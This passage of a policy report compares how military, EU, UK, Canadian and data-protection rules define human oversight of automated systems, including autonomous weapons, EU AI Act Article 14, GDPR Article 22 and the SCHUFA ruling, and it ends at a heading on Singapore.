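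Suppose the army now changes the setting so that nothing launches without the lieutenant's approval. The lieutenant is then in the loop for approving strikes, but the software still picks the targets. With 22 objects and 40 seconds before the first one arrives, the lieutenant has less than two seconds for each. The lieutenant might spare the helicopter if it looks obviously different from the other objects, but will more likely approve all 22 strikes quickly.

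The directive would classify the two settings differently. In automatic mode the battery is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would probably be exempt from senior review because it defends a base with people in it against a mass attack. With approval switched on, it might count as semi-autonomous, since such weapons may identify targets and cue them to an operator who decides whether to select them. The lieutenant might be able to approve firing on all 22 objects with one press, if they count as a discrete group like a flight of enemy aircraft. The helicopter would then be part of a group that a human had selected.

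The software that marks the objects may also be a separate product from the battery. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it matters whether such software counts as one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, because looking only at the drone or missile misses the part that makes the decision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

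### Control or judgment

Supporters of a treaty can accept most of the objection to "the loop" because they want a standard of "meaningful human control", which needn't depend on where a button is. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that people who can't predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the laws of war, which require them to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. A test of control can address this by assessing what the people involved understood about the weapon and what they could still change.

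Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous systems. The battery could be allowed under such a rule, because it fires at drones over a small area for six hours while a lieutenant watches. The same software probably would not be allowed on a truck that spent a week searching a city for vehicles to attack. The comparison depends on the targets, area, duration and supervision, as well as on any approval button.

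A treaty would also bind the states that joined it, not just one country's defence department, as the American directive does. The department's deputy secretary can waive the directive's review, and a later administration can rewrite the directive in 90 days.

The United States uses "human judgment" instead of "human control", and there is an argument for this choice. A lieutenant who approves 22 launches by reflex controls every shot, but a commander who spent an evening planning the zone and the rules probably exercised more judgment, even though she was asleep when the battery fired. A law that required control over each shot might reward reflexive approval without encouraging this kind of planning.

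The phrase "appropriate levels" also lets the amount of judgment vary. A submarine crew may have an hour to decide whether to fire a torpedo, while a ship's defenders may have seconds to stop a missile. A fixed rule that suited the submarine could leave the ship's defenders too little time to respond. Even without a new treaty, the existing laws of war apply to these weapons.

The weakness of the American test is that senior officials of the department that wants the weapon decide what is appropriate. "Appropriate" has no obvious minimum, and an outsider who disagreed with the officials would have little to cite against them. "Meaningful" at least suggests a minimum, but it is just as undefined until somebody lists what a person must know and be able to do, as Sharkey tries to do with the five levels. States that want a particular weapon will presumably judge their control over it to be meaningful.

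National policies don't all fit under one phrase or the other either. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, British defence policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". This combines a minimum requirement with a level of involvement that varies with context. A later British document uses "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

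The choice of words also has commercial consequences. The Associated Press's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic asked the military to agree by contract not to use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. Under the directive, autonomous weapons can be lawful and compatible with human judgment, so a promise to follow it would not have given Anthropic the assurance it wanted.

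### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. It is unconfirmed whether those elements refer to human judgment, human control or both.

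The conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument completed by the end of 2026.

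Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support such rules and that the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that delegates spent hours of the final night arguing over a few words.

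Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee that doesn't need consensus, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a process outside the present UN framework. Such a process could probably settle on a definition of human control sooner, but the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva could choose not to take part.

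## The EU AI Act and its draft standard on human oversight

In April 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which defined "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command". The guidelines weren't binding. The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and requires human oversight of some AI systems. CEN and CENELEC are now drafting a standard to help companies comply with this requirement.

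### The definitions of 2019

In paraphrase, the guidelines defined the three phrases like this:

- **Human in the loop.** People can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The guidelines add that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human on the loop.** People can intervene during the system's design cycle, and they monitor it in operation.
- **Human in command.** People can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. They might choose not to use it in a particular situation, set how much discretion staff have, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

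The first definition requires only that people can intervene, so the system doesn't have to wait for them. A clerk in the payments office who watches the five o'clock queue and can cancel any payment is "on the loop" in the informal sense, but arguably "in the loop" under the guidelines.

The second definition is even further from ordinary usage. A programmer who adjusts the payments software before launch and then watches a chart of its errors would seem to be "on the loop", even if the programmer had no way to stop a payment. The guidelines mention the power to override under "human in command", a phrase that Sharma and Pursiainen use for people who set the goals and limits.

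*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the full text of Article 14, the AI Act's article on human oversight. The article contains none of the three phrases and does not define "human oversight", but it lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or border control, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device or lift. Software that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, so suppose instead that a company uses software to score job applicants and automatically reject those with the lowest scores.

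A vendor can't take such software out of the high-risk category by adding a person. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, generally the organisation that develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. ISO/IEC's "external agent", which could be another program, is therefore too broad for Article 14. A program could help a recruiter find bad scores, but it couldn't be the overseer.

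Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider of the recruitment software might add a button that puts a rejected applicant back on the list, and specify that a trained recruiter checks a sample of rejections every week.

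The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column is only an illustration.

| What overseers must be able to do | In recruitment |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems | The recruiter knows that the software handles career breaks badly, and can see if rejections suddenly double |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter's training includes past cases of wrong scores that colleagues accepted |
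| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 62 is a ranking against other applicants, not a 62% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter pauses the software without losing any applications |

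None of these abilities requires the software to wait for a person. "Reverse" implies that an output may already have taken effect. A recruiter who watched the results, understood them and could reinstate applicants might satisfy Article 14 even if the software sent its rejections immediately, although Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts some decisions of this kind. "Disregard" suits software that only makes recommendations. Article 14 therefore allows for people both in and on the loop, in the informal senses.

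Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling people to do these things. Whether they do them depends largely on the deployer, whose duties are set out elsewhere in the Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal blog post, gives two examples of those duties: assigning competent human oversight and informing the people whom the decisions concern. The software may have every feature that Article 14 requires even if the deployer assigns oversight to an inexperienced person who never uses those features.

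One organisation can also have both roles. According to Data Protection Report, an employer that creates an agent to sift CVs, or uses a general-purpose AI tool to sift them, can become a provider. The employer then has to make sure that people can oversee a system whose underlying model it didn't design and may not be able to change.

### Two people for one match

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

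Suppose a stadium's cameras match a fan's face to one on a list of banned supporters. Two guards must each confirm the match before anyone turns the fan away. If one guard is absent, the fan gets in. This is an approval gate like level 5 of the 1978 scale, except that two people must approve instead of one.

The requirement to verify the match "separately" may be the hardest to meet, because a second guard who can see that the first has confirmed it might simply agree. The rule also restricts what the deployer does, not what the software displays. If a steward sees the alert and starts following the fan before either guard has looked at it, that would arguably already break the rule.

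The requirement that two people confirm a match doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The paragraph doesn't specify whether one person must still confirm the match. The only approval step in Article 14 may therefore be weaker or missing where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

### How one draft became three

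Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a stop button has to work or how much training an overseer needs. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that would fill in such details.

Human oversight was originally one topic in a larger document. The Serbian standards body, ISS (2025), described Part 1 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework" as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, still described a single document. The working group had dealt with the last requests for changes in January and then sent its text to the Commission.

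The draft standard was then split into parts. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian project dated 11 March, had the subtitle "Transparency and human oversight". By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. The reason for the split is unconfirmed.

The new numbering can easily mislead readers. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, and Spain's official guidance both refer readers to EN 18229-1 for methods of human oversight. That number now belongs to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft about logging.

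The draft on human oversight is Part 3, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). BSI published the British version, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July 2026. DIN took comments on the German version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from 7 August to 7 October. In mid-November, DIN still listed only the draft, and the outcome of the comment period is unconfirmed.

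If the result is positive, Part 3 could be published fairly quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary procedure for urgent AI standards, under which they skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and deal with the comments in the next version. If Part 3 follows this procedure, a country could support the draft as a whole but object to one of its definitions, and still see that definition published unchanged. Companies would then use that definition until a second edition.

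### What the draft covers

The German draft costs at least 105.20 euros, but DIN offers the table of contents for free. None of the headings contains the word "loop". Clause 3.4, "Terms related to human oversight", takes up about two pages, but the table of contents doesn't list its terms, so it is unconfirmed whether the draft defines "human in the loop" or even "human oversight".

The other terms relate to the AI Act, AI systems, and risk and quality management. The public portion of Part 1 gives a clue to where their definitions might come from. CEN takes the definition of an AI system from the Act with minor changes, including the description of such systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". But it takes the definition of "automated" from the same 2015 vocabulary that ISO/IEC 22989 drew on.

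Part 3 could have trouble if it combined its sources in the same way, because the Act and ISO/IEC 22989 use "autonomy" differently. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy. ISO/IEC 22989 defines levels of automation but not of autonomy, a term it reserves for systems that can change their own goal or domain. The recruitment software would therefore have some level of autonomy under the Act but none under ISO/IEC 22989.

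The headings in Part 3 use the term "designated person" for the overseer and divide oversight measures into three categories. The table below applies these categories to the recruitment software. The examples and the comparison with the loop phrases are not from the draft.

| Category | In recruitment | Nearest informal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Every Monday, a recruiter checks the previous week's rejections | Out of the loop when the software makes each decision |
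| Alert-triggered intervention | The software alerts a recruiter when it rejects an unusually large share of applicants from one university | On call, or in the loop if the software waits for an answer |
| Continuous monitoring | A recruiter watches the scores as they appear and can stop the software | On the loop |

Prior approval is not a separate category. It might come under the second category if an alert held back the rejections until the recruiter responded. The clearest sign of an approval gate is in the clauses on remote biometric identification, one of which is headed "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". That heading suggests that the software would have to withhold a match from the steward at the stadium until someone had reviewed it. Another heading refers to the reviewers' independence, which should help with the guard who simply agrees with a colleague.

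Retrospective review can count as oversight even though nobody has to be watching when a decision takes effect. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system during the period in which it is in use, and a company may use the same software for years. The Monday check could be effective if the job is still open, but it would be little help to an applicant if the job went to someone else on Friday.

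Many headings follow Article 14 closely. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and another covers moving the system to a safe state. Other headings address problems that the article doesn't mention. "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict" would be relevant to the air-defence lieutenant in the previous section, who had less than two seconds for each target. A clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" might require other safeguards for systems that are too fast for people to intervene, or it might excuse their providers from the hardest part of oversight.

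The draft also has a clause on limits to residual risk, the risk that remains after other safety measures. The clause is in the part on measures that deployers carry out, and is presumably meant to stop a provider from selling a dangerous system and relying on the customer's staff to catch its mistakes.

### What citation would change, and when the duties begin

A provider that follows the draft is not currently presumed to comply with the law. If the finished standard were cited in the Official Journal, a system that met it would be presumed to comply with the requirements of Article 14 that the standard covers. An authority that thought the recruiter had too little time to react would then have to explain why a system that met the standard still broke the law. Providers could use another method, but they would have to show that it was adequate themselves.

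Citation would also make the definitions in clause 3.4 more influential, because providers would have a good reason to follow them when designing and describing their products. It wouldn't make them the legal definitions of those terms.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation of the standard on 19 October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, providers that implement it are presumed to conform with Article 17. The presumption does not extend to human oversight. Vendors often cite a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but this is no substitute because, according to ETUC, CEN and CENELEC don't intend that standard to be harmonised under the Act.

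EN 18286 is also an encouraging precedent for Part 3. Its enquiry drew 1,288 comments and closed at the end of January 2026 without enough support, but the standard was published by July and cited in October.

Part 3 has a deadline of sorts. The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 set new dates:

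- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts

The amendment's recitals give the late arrival of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay, but the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. Article 14 will apply to new recruitment software from 2 December 2027 even if Part 3 is unfinished. Software already on the market by then will generally fall under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a company could keep using an old product that wasn't built for oversight.

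The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns a request that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho made to the Commission in November. In the case of human oversight, a job applicant who wanted to know what protection to expect from a recruiter could read Article 14 for free, but would have to buy the draft standard to read its interpretation of the article.

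### Spain's interim guidance

Companies that can't wait for a harmonised standard can use the guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, which last revised it on 10 December 2025. The guide, which isn't legally binding, uses the loop phrases that the Act left out.

According to the guide, human in command must always apply, meaning people are ultimately responsible and make the critical decisions. The deployer also chooses between two levels of autonomy. With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every action, which the guide calls *ex ante* oversight. With a human on the loop, the action is fully automatic, and a person oversees it afterwards (*ex post*) and can reverse it.

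These definitions differ from those of 2019:

| Phrase | 2019 guidelines | Spanish guide |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Can intervene in every decision cycle | Intervenes in every action, usually by validating it first |
| Human on the loop | Can intervene during the design cycle, and monitors operation | Oversees actions afterwards and can reverse them |
| Human in command | Oversees the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it | Is ultimately responsible and makes the critical decisions |

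The Spanish meaning of "in the loop" is close to the informal one. Its meaning of "on the loop" is narrower than usual, because it leaves out a person who stops an action before it happens. For example, if a recruiter has an hour to cancel each automatic rejection before it takes effect, the oversight comes before the action, but the action goes ahead by default, so the arrangement fits neither level.

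The guide isn't entirely consistent about the middle level of oversight. An earlier section describes "human participation", "human control" and "human command" in terms very similar to those of the 2019 guidelines. The middle level there, human control, covers intervention during the system's life cycle and monitoring of its operation. Nineteen pages later, the middle level is human on the loop, which means checking actions after the fact.

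For high-risk systems, the guide usually recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many actions to check, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. That is a reasonable policy, but Article 14 clearly requires an approval gate only for remote biometric identification. A provider who read only the guide might conclude that the article generally requires one.

AESIA applies its recommendation to two invented cases. In one, software proposes how much financial aid a family should get, and an official reviews the proposal before setting the amount. Approval suits this case because the decision isn't urgent and a mistake could leave a family without money it needs.

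The other case is an insulin pump. A doctor validates or adjusts each dose that the system proposes, and then the patient refills the pump. This could work for occasional doses, but if a pump proposed a new dose every five minutes, the doctor would have to approve 288 a day for each patient. The doctor would approve many of them without really checking them, and a late approval might be dangerous.

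To check whether the doctor is paying attention, the guide suggests that the provider could include a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable dose. The doctor should notice the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. The deployer uses this mode for testing and training before the system goes live, and never with real patients, because a doctor who missed the error could give a patient the wrong dose.

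### Checklists or experiments

Forced errors are a small example of what Langer and colleagues call empirical testing. They describe a range of methods for testing whether a company complies with Article 14, from checklists to experiments.

An auditor with a checklist might ask whether there is a stop button, and whether the overseer has had adequate training and been told that people tend to trust AI too much. Checklist audits are cheap and familiar, but a company could meet every item without its overseers catching any mistakes. It is also unclear where the list should end, since it could also specify the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

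In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected the decisions that needed it. Suppose the recruitment company passes the checklist and then runs such an experiment. Testers give a recruiter 200 decisions, 20 of them deliberately wrong. The recruiter corrects 6 of the 20 but also overturns 18 of the 180 that were right. This raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 32, even though the stop button and training certificate are still in order.

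Langer and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are expensive and need people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from hiring may not apply to self-driving cars, where overseers need sustained vigilance more than training in ethical reasoning. The company might also have to repeat the experiment after a software update or a change of staff, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion.

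They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. That wouldn't have helped the recruitment company, whose checklist result was clear. It might be better to require experiments where mistakes would do the most harm, since Article 14 already ties the amount of oversight to the risk.

Even a good experiment needs an agreed standard for passing. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't specify what share of errors they should catch. Testers may also disagree about which decisions are errors, because there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy them all at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it after the fact. Small businesses would also find it harder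 to know whether they were obeying the law.

Approval gates are easier to check than the rest of Article 14. An auditor at the stadium can have one guard confirm a match and see whether anyone acts on it before the second guard confirms it. A checklist is enough for this, but it can't show that either guard looked carefully at the pictures. Langer and colleagues expected the European framework and ISO/IEC 42105, a separate international draft, to guide this kind of testing. Part 3 of the framework has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", but it is unconfirmed whether the clause requires experiments with real overseers.

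## Rules on automated decisions about people

Long before the AI Act, data protection law had to deal with people who approve automated decisions without looking at them. Its rules cover decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job interview. In the EU and Britain, they depend on whether a human played a real part in the decision. Canada's rules for its federal government depend on how much harm the decision could do. Singapore has voluntary guidance that uses "human in the loop" and similar phrases.

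Suppose software scores each application for a hardship loan and recommends approval or refusal, and no decision goes out until an officer clicks "confirm". The officer is in the loop in the informal sense, even if they never open an application.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press article, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle to other decisions.

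Refusing a loan is a standard example of a significant effect. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

Read literally, "solely" would let the loans office avoid Article 22 by having an employee click to approve each decision. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, known as WP251. According to Rijo, the guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, so Article 22 still applies if a reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. Otherwise it would do little for applicants who never learn that their refusal was automated.

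The prohibition has three exceptions. The office may make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

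Human involvement has a different function in Article 22 of the GDPR than in Article 14 of the AI Act. A recruitment system is still high-risk under the AI Act if a person is added, but a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person is genuinely involved in it. Companies therefore have a reason to claim that somebody took part. Even if a recruiter's supervision of the software satisfies Article 14, rejecting an applicant the recruiter never considered could still count as a solely automated decision under Article 22.

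In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about those decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if the reviews stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices the authority objected to, but has appealed. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in such decisions. If an employee had clicked "confirm" on each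 decision, the authority would also have had to judge whether that counted as meaningful human involvement.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. However, *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the amendment. The member states have since agreed on a negotiating position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own. It is unconfirmed whether the member states' agreed position leaves Article 22 unchanged.

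### A credit score that counted as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit information agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and passes this score to lenders.

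*CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a summary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes a consumer who was refused credit based on a SCHUFA score. The consumer wanted to know the logic behind the score and asked for the data to be erased. An administrative court in Wiesbaden, hearing the dispute, asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

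The CJEU held that it was, if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when it establishes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

Without this ruling, both companies could have avoided responsibility. SCHUFA could have said that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The lender could have pointed to an employee who signed the refusal, but that employee might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

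In the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, calculating a credit score is analysis and refusing the loan is a decision. Under the CJEU's ruling, the scoring can itself legally count as the decision if the lender mostly follows the score. An approval gate at the lender therefore doesn't necessarily help the credit agency, because it may come after the step that legally counts as the decision.

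"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score probably meets the test, even if an employee reads each file. The test probably doesn't cover a bank that treats the score as one factor among several and often lends to people with poor scores. Many lenders will fall somewhere in between, and an agency can't easily tell which of its customers meet the test.

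A second CJEU ruling, in February 2025, made it harder for companies to keep the logic of automated decisions secret. According to Rijo, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or a court rather than simply refuse. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

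### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, such as using a loan applicant's past behaviour to predict whether they will repay.

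Regulators had used "meaningful" to interpret "solely", and in Britain the word is now in the statute. The Act doesn't define it, but the responsible minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. A future minister could presumably decide that a particular form of sign-off is enough.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Britain generally allows significant automated decisions as long as there are safeguards. The loans office must tell applicants about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data are still prohibited, with exceptions. The office also can't make solely automated decisions if it relies on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for certain pre-approved purposes.

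The same section of the Act sets a much more lenient test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process doesn't include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an analyst could have rejected a recommendation but didn't read it, the decision wouldn't be entirely automated, because the analyst had the opportunity to reject it.

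Police forces have the same "meaningful" test as the loans office, but they can leave out the usual safeguards if those would, for example, prejudice a criminal investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

### What the British regulator expects of a reviewer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains how it reads the new test in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from 31 March ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making). A human reviewer should:

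- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The list isn't exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision. If the loans office makes 1,000 decisions a month and a manager checks 50 of them, the other 950 have no meaningful human involvement, however careful the manager is. Under the draft, organisations should also record how the human took part.

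Designing the software doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Typing in the applicant's data for the system to process doesn't count either. The requirement therefore excludes part of what the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines called "on the loop", which included intervention during the design cycle. It also excludes people who only labelled the training data, although they would be "in the loop" in machine learning's broad sense.

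One of the ICO's examples passes the test. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning. In another example, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time from customers' spending and repayment history. This fails the test because a person reviews a limit only after it has been set, and only if the customer challenges it.

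The timing rule affects veto windows. Suppose the loans office changes its software so that refusals go out after an hour unless the officer cancels them. If the officer reads every application within the hour and is free to cancel, the involvement could be meaningful, even though refusal is the default. With an approval gate, the involvement isn't meaningful if the officer clicks approve without reading. So whether an office uses a veto window or an approval gate doesn't settle whether its decisions are solely automated.

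The ICO's draft doesn't treat an outcome as the system's decision if the system only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An office that automatically refused everyone with less than a year at their address might therefore argue that a human made that decision when setting the rule. Software that weighed ten facts about each applicant would fall under the provisions, even though applicants might prefer it to the crude rule.

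The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* also separates "human involvement" from "human intervention". Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply. Intervention is a review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. ISO/IEC 22989 uses "human intervention" differently, describing an automated system as one that functions without it. An engineer and a data protection officer could therefore agree that a system needs human intervention and mean different things.

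The ICO's draft guidance was not final by autumn 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, that the ICO expected to finish the guidance in the summer, and that a statutory code of practice should take effect no earlier than 2027. The contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the ICO's AI and ADM guidance products as "forthcoming". The previous guidance remains available until the ICO finishes the update, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Clearer guidance seems necessary, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

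### Canada's four levels of impact

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments. Before a department puts a system into production, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results, which it must update when the system's functions or scope change. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, and an appendix to the directive sets requirements for each level, including the role people must play.

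According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score depends on factors including the system's design and data, and the type and impact of the decision.

These levels measure impact, not automation. Software that renews parking permits without any human help might have a low level, because a mistake would be minor and soon corrected, whereas a tool that only summarises asylum files for an official might have a high one, because a misleading summary could contribute to someone's deportation. The order would be reversed on a scale of automation. A "level 4" system in Canada is therefore not comparable to a Level 4 car, which is classified by its degree of automation.

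The directive also differs from Article 22 in scope. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, broadly those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department can't avoid the directive by adding an official just to confirm each recommendation, because the software would still support the decision.

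Sensible requirements would probably let software decide alone where the impact is low and leave the final decision to an official where it is high. What the current version of Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires of people at each of its four levels is unconfirmed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has reviewed the directive several times, and its page about the fourth review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date for the results. A department that relies on an older copy could therefore be following outdated requirements.

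Linking the human role to impact lets officials spend more of their limited time on decisions with serious consequences, such as asylum claims, than on routine ones, such as parking permits. But the level of human involvement depends on the department's own answers to a questionnaire about its system, so a department that underestimates the harm could end up with too little. Publishing the results guards against this only if someone outside the department reads them.

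### Singapore's three approaches

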